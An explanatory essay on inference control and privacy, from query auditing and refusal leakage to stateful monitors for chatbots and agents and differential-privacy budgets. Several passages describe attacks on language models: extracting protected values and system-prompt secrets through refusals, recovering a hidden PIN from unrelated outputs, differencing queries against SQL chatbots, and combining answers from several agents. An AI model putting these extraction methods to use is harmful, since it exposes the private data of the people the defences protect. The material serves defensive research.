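Suppose a payroll database gives total salaries for groups drawn from four coworkers, Ann, Bob, Cal and Dee. An auditing program writes each question as a row of four numbers, with a 1 for each person the total covers and a 0 for everyone else. It then adds and subtracts rows, as in solving simultaneous equations, until they are as simple as possible. If a row with only one non-zero number remains, the user can work out that person's salary. Otherwise, the user can't work out anyone's salary from the totals.

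| New question | Simplified rows (Ann, Bob, Cal, Dee) | Salaries exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bob and Cal | (1, 1, 1, 0) | None |
| Ann, Bob and Dee | (1, 1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, −1) | None |
| Cal and Dee | (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) | Cal's and Dee's |

If the three totals are $153,000, $139,000 and $108,000, Cal earns half of (153,000 − 139,000 + 108,000), or $61,000, and Dee earns the remaining $47,000 of the $108,000. The auditor therefore refuses the third question. No two of these totals reveal what anyone earns, so a check that compared answers only in pairs would have allowed all three.

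The auditor could safely answer a different third question, the total for Ann, Cal and Dee. If Ann earned $2,000 more and the other three each earned $1,000 less, all three totals would stay the same, so they can't reveal anyone's exact salary. A rule that let any two groups share at most one person would have refused even the second question. Exact auditing therefore allows more answers than an overlap limit, but with n people the auditor can still give at most n − 1 totals that add new information, because n independent totals would determine every salary.

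Chin and Ozsoyoglu proposed a system of this kind, Audit Expert, in 1982. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* describes the original version as suitable only for small databases. A static version, which fixes the permitted questions in advance, needs less storage and time and can handle large databases. It also needs no record of past questions, so a per-response filter could enforce it.

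### Why yes-or-no data is harder

The test above assumes a salary can be any number. It can fail when the database counts how many people have a trait, such as an illness, because each person's value is then either 0 or 1. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, include an example with three sums over four unknowns. Many sets of numbers satisfy all three sums, but only one consists entirely of 0s and 1s.

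The three totals that were safe for salaries have the same weakness. Suppose Ann and Bob are ill and the other two are not. The count is 2 for Ann, Bob and Cal, 2 for Ann, Bob and Dee, and 1 for Ann, Cal and Dee. The first count is one higher than the third, and those groups differ only in having Bob or Dee, so Bob is ill and Dee isn't. The first two counts are equal, so Cal, like Dee, isn't ill. Ann must then be ill, because the first count is 2. Anyone with these three counts can work out all four values, whoever is ill.

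To audit such data exactly, a program has to check whether anyone has the same value in every list of 0s and 1s that fits the answers. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved that this problem is *coNP-complete*, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Jonsson and Krokhin's *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (2008) works out which kinds of question a program can audit quickly when each value comes from a finite list. In the table, "hard" means coNP-complete, even for yes-or-no data.

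| What the database gives | Auditing |
|---|---|
| Maximums only | Fast |
| Minimums only | Fast |
| Both maximums and minimums | Hard |
| Totals | Hard |
| Totals, but only the remainder after division by the number of possible values | Fast |
| Averages | Hard |
| Medians | Hard |

Jonsson and Krokhin's full result, that every kind of question is either fast or coNP-complete to audit, depended on a conjecture that Bulatov and Zhuk each proved in 2017. They also considered auditors that refuse when the answers would narrow a value to a few possibilities instead of one. Such auditors would suit many real secrets, since revealing that someone has one of two illnesses can be nearly as harmful as revealing which. But for some kinds of question, a program can quickly check whether at most K possibilities remain, while checking for K + 1 is hard.

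These results describe the worst case. The census researchers' software solved similar problems for millions of small blocks, so an operator could probably audit counts about small groups. A faster check exists for yes-or-no data. Shmatikov describes a theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues under which the answers reveal nobody's value if each person has a partner with the opposite value who appears in exactly the same questions, because swapping the partners' values would leave every answer unchanged. However, this check rejects some safe questions. It also relies on the true values, which creates a different problem.

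### What a refusal reveals

Shmatikov takes an example from Nissim, one of the researchers who discovered that refusals leak information. A user asks for the sum of three people's values, and the database answers 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses.

A user who knows that three people's values add up to 15 asks for the largest, which must be at least 5. If it were 7, the user wouldn't know who had it or how the other two shared the remaining 8, so the auditor would have no reason to refuse. The answer exposes someone only if it is exactly 5, because all three values must then be 5. If the auditor refuses, the user can therefore work out every value anyway.

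A refusal can also reveal information later, when combined with another answer. In another of Nissim's examples, every value is between 0 and 100, and the auditor tries to stop users from learning any value to within about 1. A user asks for the sum of the first two values, and the auditor refuses. This implies that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third, which is 50. The second value can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50. An auditor that checks only past answers misses this disclosure because it doesn't account for its own refusal.

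The leak can affect a whole database. Suppose an auditor for yes-or-no data refuses to count the ill people in a pair whenever the count is 0 or 2, since either would settle both values. If Ann and Bob are ill, three questions produce these responses:

- Ann and Bob: refused, so they have the same status.
- Bob and Cal: 1, so they differ.
- Cal and Dee: refused, so they have the same status.

Only two lists fit. Either Ann and Bob are ill, or Cal and Dee are. Anyone who knows one person's status can work out the rest. With 1,000 people, this takes 999 questions. Kenthapadi's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, reports that attackers could use some earlier auditors to expose a large fraction of the people in a database.

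One response is an auditor that works out everything a refusal has revealed and includes it when checking later questions, as described in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014). The method covers sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics. It would prevent the second of Nissim's disclosures, which needed a later answer. But the first needed only the refusal, so an auditor also has to consider what a refusal would reveal before making it.

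### Deciding without the data

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a more thorough solution in 2005, called a *simulatable* auditor. Someone could predict whether such an auditor will refuse from only the past questions, the past answers and the new question. The user already has all of this, so a refusal gives them no new information about the data.

A simulatable auditor considers every database that fits the past answers and refuses if the new answer would expose someone in any of them. After giving the sum of 15, it refuses to give the largest value whether the three values are 5, 5 and 5 or 2, 4 and 9. The test for salary totals is already simulatable because it uses only the rows of 0s and 1s, not the salaries.

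The guarantee is that refusals don't leak information. How much the answers can reveal depends on how the auditor defines a disclosure. If it refuses only when a user could learn an exact value, the user may still learn that a salary is between $60,000 and $62,000.

But the auditor also refuses many harmless questions. In the example, it would withhold the largest value from everyone to hide one unlikely case. With yes-or-no data, a simulatable auditor that forbids every exact disclosure has to refuse even the first count anyone asks for, because any count might turn out to include everyone in the group, which would expose them all.

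Kenthapadi's thesis therefore adds a looser definition based on probability. The auditor estimates how much an answer is likely to change what a user believes about someone's value. If about 40% of people have a trait, a count of how many people in a group of 1,000 have it will almost certainly be near 400, which reveals little about any one of them. The auditor can ignore the tiny chance that all 1,000 have it. But this requires assumptions about how common the trait is and what users believe beforehand.

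*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* applies similar reasoning to a single person's secrets. The system keeps a probability for each value the user might consider possible, and refuses a question if the answer would reveal too much under any possible value of the secret. One example query asks whether someone's birthday falls within the next seven days. Suppose nobody may become more than 10% sure of a birth date. A "no" would be harmless because it leaves 358 dates, but a "yes" leaves seven, or a 14% chance for each. The system must therefore refuse the question for everyone, including someone whose birthday is six months away. Tracking the probabilities exactly also becomes impractical when there are many possible secrets and the questions are complex.

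### How often an auditor refuses

Auditors remain more useful for totals of ordinary numbers. In *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) found that an auditor can keep answering queries for totals over a large database with few refusals over time. They also developed efficient auditors for maximums, alone or mixed with minimums. Even when refusals are rare overall, someone who asks about small, overlapping groups, as a manager might, will be refused sooner.

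Changes to the data can make auditing easier or harder. When Ann gets a raise, her new salary is a new unknown, so the auditor adds a column to its rows and can allow more totals than before. If Eve joins the office, subtracting the old total from the new one could reveal her salary, so the auditor has to keep the old rows and add a column for her. The totals before and after Ann's raise reveal the size of the raise without revealing either salary, so the auditor would miss this disclosure. An operator who wants to keep raises secret has to set the auditor to protect differences too.

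### Refusals by chatbots

A filter that checks an answer before blocking it is not simulatable, because its decision can depend on the secret. Suppose the firm's chatbot has a filter that blocks any answer identifying the employee who complained. A user asks about each colleague in turn whether that person complained. The chatbot truthfully says no for all but one, and the filter blocks the remaining answer, which tells the user who complained.

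The filter could avoid this by blocking the question for every name, which it can do from the prompt alone. Output filters are usually better at catching harmful text, but a prompt-only filter is safer here, provided its rules don't depend on the secret either. Blocking every name would also block answers that clear colleagues who had nothing to do with the complaint.

Several studies have found such leaks in language models. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) showed that filters meant to stop a model from repeating its training data can help an attacker extract private information. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) reports that even an unexplained refusal can reveal that a request overlaps with confidential text in the model's instructions.

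A refusal can also state the secret outright. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports that models given a protected value leaked it in 52 of 895 extraction trials, and that 27 of those leaks were refusals that quoted the value. A per-response filter could catch these refusals because the value is in the text.

Even a well-worded refusal may not protect a secret if the model has that secret while it writes other answers. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026), researchers put a four-digit PIN in a model's instructions and discarded every output that contained the PIN, its digits in another order, or a number that differed from it by one digit. The remaining outputs still carried slight traces of the PIN, and enough of them together singled it out from 10,000 possibilities. The analysis used the probabilities the model assigned to its words, which an ordinary user may not be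 able to see. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in ordinary prose, where routine answers gave clues to facts in a user's stored memories.

An auditor can't detect these traces by checking what the answers mean. The safest design keeps the secret out of the model's input until a separate program has approved the question. That program should have the transcript but not the records.

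### Training a model to refuse indirect questions

Many chatbots answer questions about a database by translating them into SQL, the standard database query language. In *SAFENLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this and to refuse questions that would complete a disclosure. The model receives the table and column names, a rule in plain English, the earlier questions with their SQL, and the new question. One rule forbids access to the names of students with learning disabilities. The model reasons about whether the new question is safe given the earlier ones, and the system then runs the SQL or refuses.

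Few real examples of such conversations are available, so the researchers used a language model to generate 28,883 from 2,000 artificial databases. The unsafe conversations covered nine patterns, including differencing. For many unsafe conversations, they made a safe counterpart by replacing a query that the disclosure depended on.

The researchers trained two small open-weight models in two stages. Each model first learned from worked examples of the reasoning. It then wrote eight responses to each training question, and software checked whether the safety verdict was right and whether the SQL returned the right data. The model learned to prefer responses that were right on both counts. If only one part of a response was wrong, the researchers replaced the correct part with the matching part of a good response, so that the model learned only from the mistake.

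The table shows Llama 3 8B's results on two tests. The researchers built ShieldSQL with the same process as the training data, then had students check it. SecureSQL is an earlier test based on other databases. GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024, had no special training.

| | Before training | After training | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldSQL: all verdicts correct | 52.4% | 84.6% | 79.1% |
| Differencing refused | 52.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
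| Inference from aggregates refused | 53.3% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Leaks among unrelated questions refused | 52.8% | 63.9% | 41.7% |
| Harmless questions allowed | 57.3% | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| SecureSQL: all verdicts correct | 54.9% | 64.4% | 60.2% |
| Attacks using prior knowledge refused | 77.3% | 54.0% | 89.1% |
| Harmless questions allowed | 43.6% | 79.1% | 45.5% |

The gain on ShieldSQL is large, especially for differencing, and suggests that a small model can learn to use a conversation's history. The gain is much smaller on SecureSQL, which is the better test of unfamiliar attacks. There, the trained model refused more of the attacks that relied on inference (69.5%, up from 56.9%) but fewer of those that relied on prior knowledge. It also refused only 45.0% of direct requests for protected data, down from 74.1%.

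Errors on harmless questions would matter more in daily use than would appear from the table. If one conversation in 100 were an attack, a model with the ShieldSQL error rates would catch eight or nine attacks in 1,000 conversations and wrongly refuse about 155 harmless ones. The trained model also returned the right data for only 33.9% of ShieldSQL's harmless questions, up from 26.9% before training. Larger current models would probably write better SQL.

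Liu and colleagues' model never receives the query results, so its refusals can't depend directly on the stored values. In this respect it resembles a simulatable auditor. A refusal can still reveal the rule, which may be sensitive if it names a particular student. Without the results, the model also can't distinguish a group of 40 members from a group of one.

Unlike an auditor's verdicts, the model's aren't guaranteed to be correct, so it may allow a disclosure that the matrix test would always catch, such as the third total in the payroll example. A chatbot that writes SQL could use both methods. A program would convert each query for a total into a row of 0s and 1s for the matrix test, and the model would judge the questions that don't fit the test. The training conversations had only one to three questions each, so the results don't show how well the model would do after 50.

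### What the stored answers leave out

An auditor's conclusions hold only for someone who knows nothing beyond the stored answers. Ann can subtract her own salary from each of the three otherwise safe salary totals to get the sums for Bob and Cal, Bob and Dee, and Cal and Dee, and then solve for all three salaries. The auditor could prevent this by adding a row for what Ann already knows, but it has no way to list everything colleagues have told her. It also can't combine histories that it can't link, so two accounts could split the three payroll questions between them.

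Prose is also difficult to audit because the auditor needs to know exactly which possibilities each answer rules out. It could work this out for the four answers about the employee who complained, since the department, office, starting year and family detail could all be columns in the staff records. After the first three answers, about four people still fit. A simulatable auditor would then refuse the family question if any possible reply could leave only one of them.

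But suppose the chatbot instead replies that the employee has found things difficult since the team moved. That description might fit three people or 300, depending on what the reader knows about the team and what counts as difficult. It can't be written as an equation, so a program can't combine it exactly with the other answers. A language model could estimate how many people it fits, but the auditor's decision would then be only as reliable as that estimate.

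## Running accounts of what a conversation or agent has disclosed

Several research groups have built stateful monitors for ordinary text, which a program can't audit exactly. These monitors estimate how much a conversation has disclosed, without proving that the estimate is right.

For each message, most of these monitors extract the personal details, add any new ones to a record of those from earlier messages, and calculate a risk score from the whole record. If the score passes a threshold, they mask the details or withhold the message.

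The simplest score is a count. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026), which measures leaks from chatbots that look up documents, counts the distinct items disclosed since the first turn. If a chatbot reveals an email address at turn 2, repeats it at turn 5 and reveals a phone number at turn 7, the count is two. An address the user typed first doesn't count, because the user already had it. A count weights every item equally, so a full birth date adds no more to the score than a person's sex.

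### A score for the whole conversation

Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, describes a program that gives different weights to different details. It runs between a user and a chatbot, and protects the user's details from the company that hosts the chatbot's model. It processes each message as follows:

1. Presidio, with some added text patterns, finds details such as names, places and salaries.
2. The program immediately blocks the most dangerous items, such as social security and card numbers.
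3. It adds the other details to a record of the session and updates the score.
4. If the score is below the threshold, it sends the message on without further changes. Otherwise, it replaces the details in the whole conversation so far with realistic false ones and sends the altered version.
5. When the reply arrives, it restores the real details before the user reads it.

Each type of detail has a weight w, such as 0.3 for an organisation, 0.5 for a location, 0.6 for a name or salary, and 0.9 for a date of birth. The score is the sum, over all types recorded so far, of

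w × (1 + 0.3d)

where d is the number of other types in the record. Each new type therefore also raises the contribution of the earlier ones. In one of Panjwani's examples, a bank customer gives four details over seven turns. The formula produces these scores:

| Turn | New detail | Sum of weights | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Name | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 4 | City | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.43 |
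| 5 | Employer | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.24 |
| 7 | Income | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.80 |

With a threshold of 2.0, the program would start replacing details at turn 5, and with a threshold of 2.5, at turn 7.

Panjwani tested the program on four invented conversations. The table shows when it started replacing details.

| Conversation | Length | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 2.0 | Threshold 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 8 turns | Turn 4 | Turn 4 | Turn 4 |
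| Hiring | 7 turns | Turn 2 | Turn 2 | Turn 2 |
| Finance | 8 turns | Turn 2 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
| General | 10 turns | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 5 |

Panjwani reports that, at a threshold of 2.0, no real details reached the company hosting the model, compared with three to six types of detail in the Presidio baseline. But this result can't cover details in messages sent before the score reached the threshold. The company could also compare those messages with the altered copies it received later and work out which real name each false name replaced.

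CAMP relies on Presidio to find details, so a filter without memory could use the same detector and replace everything it found from the first message. Waiting lets the chatbot use the real details for longer. However, Panjwani found that replies stayed coherent and appropriate after the replacement, so there is little reason to wait.

The score also ignores how rare a detail is, so living in New York adds as much as living in a village of 200 people. In the employee example, the program might recognise the office as a location and the firm as an organisation, giving a score of 1.04, which is below every threshold tested. The program also misses details that people only imply, as Panjwani acknowledges.

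### An allowance for each private object

*PlanTwin* keeps a separate account for each private object, such as a file or log, that an AI agent works with. The original text stays on the user's machine, where software replaces each object with a short abstract description. A more capable model in the cloud plans the work from these descriptions.

The descriptions can still identify an object when their fields are combined. In one test, an attacker tried to match a description to the right file among 15 candidates. The attacker succeeded 33.5% of the time using only the file's type, 78.6% using its type and role, and 94.1% using all the disclosed fields. Random guessing was right 6.6% of the time.

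*PlanTwin* therefore gives each object a disclosure limit. Revealing the object's type adds 0.5 to its total, revealing its role adds 2, and revealing each link to another object adds 3. Repeating a field adds nothing. If a file had a limit of 8, the software could reveal its type, its role and one link, for a total of 5.5, but would refuse to reveal a second link, which would bring the total to 8.5.

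The researchers ran 58 tasks in a row without renewing the allowances. Planning quality, which measures how well the approved actions match those each task needs, fell only from 0.773 to 0.767 overall. It fell much more on coding tasks, from 0.753 to 0.520, because the agent kept returning to the same files. It improved on tasks involving documents and security, which the researchers attribute to context left over from earlier tasks. The software excluded eight objects entirely because describing them would have exceeded their allowances.

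The measured leakage, which is the share of the allowance used, rose from 0.611 to 1.0. A value of 1.0 means that the allowances had run out, not that an observer could identify every object. The measure can fall when the software is allowed to reveal more. In a separate test, raising the allowances by half lowered measured leakage from 0.626 to 0.466 because more of each allowance went unused.

The matching test ran without allowances, so it doesn't measure how much protection they add. Disclosing type and role together uses 2.5 of an allowance, so any allowance of 2.5 or more permits the disclosure that let the attacker identify 78.6% of files.

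The paper proves limits on cumulative disclosure, but it doesn't present the allowance as a full guarantee of the kind that privacy budgets provide in differential privacy. The proofs assume that each field uses up at least the natural logarithm of the number of values it might distinguish. An object's type has six possible values, so the deduction could need to be as much as 1.8, but the prototype deducts 0.5.

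### Estimating how many people still fit

*Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called BRANCH that estimates the size of the anonymity set, which neither of these scores does. A language model splits a text's details into a chain of questions about population statistics, answers them from what it learned in training, and multiplies the results.

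For a mother who works in technology in a particular town, the model might estimate that the town has 50,000 residents, that 4% of them work in technology, and that 20% of those workers are mothers, which leaves 400 people. Each percentage applies only to the group left by the previous step, so the estimate can account for details that tend to occur together. Without this structure, models often made mistakes such as treating autism and social anxiety as unrelated.

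The model's estimate of how many people fit a description was within a factor of five of the researchers' figure for 73% of the texts. If ten people fit a description, any estimate from 2 to 50 would count as correct, an error of up to 2.3 bits in either direction. This is accurate enough to distinguish a risky post from a safe one, but not to decide whether one more answer would identify someone. Estimates were about 37% less accurate when the model's repeated attempts varied widely, so a monitor could treat wide variation as a warning that the estimate may be unreliable.

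Zheng and colleagues point out that even if the estimate is one, naming the person might take a friend who already knows about the events described. A monitor therefore has to make an assumption about how much the reader knows.

In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) added a lighter version of BRANCH to PAPILLON, a system in which a small local model rewrites a user's request before sending it to a stronger remote model. They used 166 real requests to tune the local model's instructions, aiming to improve the replies and increase the estimated size of the anonymity set.

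The results were disappointing. The anonymity score, which runs from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, changed by fewer than five points for all six local models. Disclosure of explicit personal details, which the tuning didn't penalise, rose for four of them. One possible reason is that the estimator assumes a population of 400 million when it can't find a better starting point. If it also can't estimate how common the remaining details are, it will rate the request as very safe.

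Errors in extracting details add to this problem. Before tuning, the best extractor Li, Yu and Hirschberg tested found 79.3% of the details in a set of sample texts. If it had that chance of finding each detail, independently of the others, it would find all four details about the employee who complained only about 40% of the time. If it missed just the family detail, the estimate would be about four matching people, when probably only one fits. BRANCH's accuracy figure doesn't include such errors, because people had marked the details in advance.

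*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a more rigorous approach for a hospital that wants to release case summaries. A simulated attacker compares each summary with a database of candidates and produces a shortlist that contains the real patient with a chosen level of confidence. The hospital can withhold or edit any summary whose shortlist is too short. The method needs a suitable database and checks one document at a time.

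### Matching a transcript to a registry

A hospital can also count matches directly, at least for testing. *PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a local model that acts as an emergency doctor and consults stronger remote models, which can ask follow-up questions. The patients came from real hospital records with their identities removed.

To measure the risk, another language model reads every message sent during a visit and extracts facts such as the patient's age, sex, vital signs and main complaint. It combines facts from different messages, and software counts how many of the registry's 205,504 patients match them. To link visits, the software counts only the patients who match every visit, as in the intersection attack on the two hospitals' tables.

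The table shows how often ten or fewer patients matched. "Delegation" is an untrained local model with instructions to protect privacy.

| Local model | System | One visit | All the patient's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Delegation | 48% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 12B | PAPILLON | 1% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | PrivMeSA | 0% | 0% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | Delegation | 74% | 99% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | PAPILLON | 42% | 91% |
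| Granite 4.2 8B | PrivMeSA | 0% | 0% |

PAPILLON rewrites each message separately, so these results show fairly directly what a filter on single messages can do. With the better local model, it protected most patients even after the attacker linked their visits. With the weaker one, most visits looked safe on their own, but almost every patient had ten or fewer matches across all visits. A monitor that kept no record of earlier visits would miss much of this risk.

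PrivMeSA trains the local model to balance correct medical predictions against disclosure. As in the MosaicLeaks training, the penalty depends on what all the messages reveal together. In one case, the untrained model described an 81-year-old woman with shortness of breath in enough detail that only two patients matched. The trained model called her an older adult and declined to give her work history, so 22,799 patients matched. PrivMeSA's predictions were also more accurate on average than those of the other two systems (59.2% with Gemma, compared with 56.4% for delegation and 52.6% for PAPILLON).

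Wang and colleagues also tried basing the anonymity reward on three linked visits instead of one. In this shorter experiment, 96% of patients had ten or fewer matches across their visits, compared with 61% when each visit was rewarded separately. The untrained model had already narrowed most linked histories to a single patient, so revealing less in one visit rarely changed the reward. Rewarding each visit separately gave the model a useful signal, and visits that reveal less also protect the patient when someone links them.

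The zeros in the table depend on the attacker, which didn't try to match test results, for example. Someone who knew a patient's results might narrow the list further. The training also has to include realistic questions. A version trained with remote models that never asked for personal information disclosed some in 81% of cases when the remote models later asked for it.

### When each agent holds one part

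A company may divide its data among several AI agents, so that no single agent has enough information to judge the risk. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests this in 119 invented scenarios. In one, separate agents hold customers' names, purchases and insurance claims. An attacker questions each agent, learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and concludes that he is worried about his heart.

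The attacker in these tests received a correct plan of what to ask, so the results are closer to a worst case than to everyday use. The tests also included harmless questions that required combining answers from several agents.

The study compared two main defences. In the "theory of mind" defence, each agent uses its own history to estimate what the questioner already knows and intends, and refuses if the next answer looks dangerous. In the "collaborative consensus" defence, the agents pool their histories and vote on whether to answer, and a single vote against blocks the answer. Both defences also give the agents a list of sensitive combinations.

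Each cell below gives the share of harmful attempts that failed completely, followed by the share of harmless tasks that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| With the list of combinations | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
| With the list and its own history | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
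| Theory of mind | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| One agent voting several times | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Collaborative consensus | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

With a history alone, Qwen3-32B blocked slightly fewer leaks than without one, while GPT-5 improved from 75.9% to 92.1%. A model therefore has to reason well about a history to benefit from it. Current models would probably do better than these, which all date from 2025.

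Collaborative consensus gave the best balance for Gemini, but sharing histories may not be what blocks the leaks. With both Qwen and Gemini, a single agent that voted several times using only its own history blocked more leaks than collaborative consensus did. The shared record seems to help more with recognising harmless questions. Around a third of harmless tasks failed under collaborative consensus, but a similar share failed with step-by-step reasoning alone, so the defence didn't cause most of those failures.

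Patil and colleagues could list the sensitive combinations because they had designed the scenarios, an advantage that an operator wouldn't have.

### How a record can lead to more disclosure

Many chatbots already keep a record of earlier conversations to personalise their answers. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) found that using this record also leads people to disclose more.

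The researchers simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes, such as age, occupation and income, taken from a real census survey response. Each user had 80 sessions with a chatbot that either could or couldn't consult summaries of earlier sessions. The researchers kept summaries in both cases and had a model infer the attributes from them, so the only difference was whether the chatbot could use the summaries while talking.

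By the later sessions, the model could infer more attributes from conversations with memory than from those without, for all four chatbot models tested. The chatbot mentioned or assumed something from an earlier session, and the user confirmed it, often adding a detail that went into the next summary. About 38% of the responses with memory carried forward a value from an earlier session. After the chatbot's first response in a session, users stated an attribute's exact value in 18.5% of their messages with memory, compared with 12.1% without.

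To test whether this process reinforces itself, the researchers edited the chatbot's responses for ten sessions to remove every mention of certain attributes. Users then disclosed an exact value for the first time for 37 of every 1,000 of these attributes, compared with 58 of every 1,000 attributes whose mentions were not removed. The reduction was 2.3 times what the effect of each response on the user's next message would predict, so earlier mentions must also have led to later ones.

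Users couldn't easily stop the model from inferring their attributes. Correcting a false assumption reveals the true value, and refusing to answer can also give it away. Among simulated users instructed not to state their attributes, those without health insurance refused to discuss insurance more often than others. After a refusal, the model became more likely to infer that a user was uninsured, even when the user had insurance.

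Most of the evidence comes from simulated users, but in a pilot with eight people, the model also inferred more new attributes for every participant during periods when the chatbot used its memory.

The most effective remedy was to tell the chatbot not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm personal attributes unless the user raised them. This reduced leakage to about the level seen without memory, while responses stayed as helpful and kept most of their continuity with earlier sessions. Anonymising the user's messages or the stored summaries lost much more of that continuity. A rule about what each response may mention can therefore reduce disclosure that builds up over many sessions.

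A monitor can avoid this feedback by keeping its record away from the model that writes the responses, as CAMP does. The record still brings together the details that the monitor is meant to keep apart, so anyone who obtains it gets them all. CAMP limits this risk by discarding its table of real and false details when the session ends, but a monitor that links sessions has to keep its record for longer.

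*Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (Boyd, 2026) proposes a way to check the risk without giving any one company a readable record. People contribute their attributes to a shared database, which the system splits between two servers so that neither can read it alone. A user can ask whether a combination of details fits fewer people than a set threshold. The servers calculate the answer together without learning the user's details or the number of matches.

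This would replace a language model's guess about the population with a count of real people, but only those who had joined. It requires the two servers to follow the protocol and not share what they hold. The user receives only a yes or no, but Boyd counts the full series of these answers as information an attacker could use.

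## Privacy budgets that cover all answers together

Differential privacy gives a proven limit on how much any one person's data can affect the full set of answers, whatever else the reader knows. Monitors for ordinary text can only estimate how much a conversation has disclosed.

### The guarantee for one answer

Take two versions of a database, D and D′, that are the same except that only one of them includes a particular person's record. A system M that adds randomness to its answers is differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

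Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

whichever version includes the record. Epsilon (ε) limits how much the record can change the probability of any answer. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance for rare failures. If δ is zero, the guarantee is *pure* differential privacy.

The standard example, used in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016), is a noisy count. One person can change a count by at most 1. To hide that difference, the database adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This distribution peaks at zero, and its height falls by a factor of e^ε with each step of 1 away from the peak.

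Suppose a firm publishes a noisy count of the employees who complained this year, with an epsilon of 0.5. A colleague knows that 11 other people complained and wants to know whether Ann did too. An exact count of 11 or 12 would settle the question. With the noise, the published figure is 14 or more with a probability of 18.4% if Ann complained and 11.2% if she didn't. The first probability is 1.65 times the second, which is e^0.5, and no figure gives a larger ratio. If the colleague initially thinks the two cases are equally likely, they can be at most 62% sure that Ann complained after seeing the figure. The noise typically changes the count by two or three, which matters for a count of 12 but hardly at all for a count of 1,200.

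This limit already assumes that the colleague knows everything about everyone else, so more outside information can't weaken it. But differential privacy doesn't stop people from learning about Ann through general patterns. If the figures show that almost everyone in her office of 200 people complained, a reader can conclude that she probably did, and could do so even if the database left out her record.

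The guarantee also holds after *post-processing*, which is anything someone does with a private answer without consulting the data again. A language model can round the noisy count, compare it with public figures or write a paragraph about it. Any result corresponds to some set of original answers, and the inequality already covers every such set. If the model reads the records again while writing, that is a new use of the data and needs its own guarantee.

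### Why the guarantees add up

If one answer can change the odds by a factor of e^ε₁ and another by e^ε₂, both together can change them by e^(ε₁ + ε₂). Under this basic rule of composition, the epsilons add up and so do the deltas, even if the user chooses each question after reading the earlier answers. The rule also accounts for the averaging attack on fresh noise. If a user asks for the same count 400 times, with an epsilon of 0.5 each time, the total epsilon is 200, which is far too high to protect anyone.

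When each epsilon is small, a more careful calculation gives a lower total. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, state the rule as

total ε = √(2 ln(1/δ) × Σε²) + Σ ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

where Σ means the sum over all the answers. For 1,000 answers with an epsilon of 0.1 each, the basic rule gives 100, but this one gives 21.6 if δ is one in a million. The total is lower because some answers happen to suggest that a person is in the data and others that they are not, so their effects partly cancel.

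This saving disappears at the epsilon values researchers use for chatbots. In *From One Query to Many*, a survey of private retrieval systems, Zhang (2026) considers 100 answers, each with an epsilon of 10 and a delta of 0.0001. Together, they have an epsilon of 1,000 and a delta of 0.01. Even the best possible general rule lowers this epsilon by less than 0.0001.

An epsilon of 10 is already weak, since it allows one answer to change the odds by a factor of about 22,000. With an epsilon of 1,000, the factor has 435 digits. A particular system may leak less than the general rule allows, but none of the papers in Zhang's survey that give per-answer guarantees proves a limit for a series of answers. Such a guarantee has the same gap as a per-response filter, because it covers each answer only in isolation.

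### Keeping the total within a budget

The composition rules above assume that the operator fixes the number of answers and their epsilons in advance. A chatbot's operator usually can't do this, because users decide what to ask next after reading the answers. Rogers and colleagues give the example of an analyst who keeps asking for noisy counts until one exceeds a threshold, so the number of questions depends on the data and on chance.

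They proposed two tools for this situation. A *privacy odometer* keeps a running upper bound on the privacy loss. A *privacy filter* starts with a total budget and halts before the loss exceeds it. Unlike a content filter, a privacy filter only adds up privacy losses and doesn't check the content of answers.

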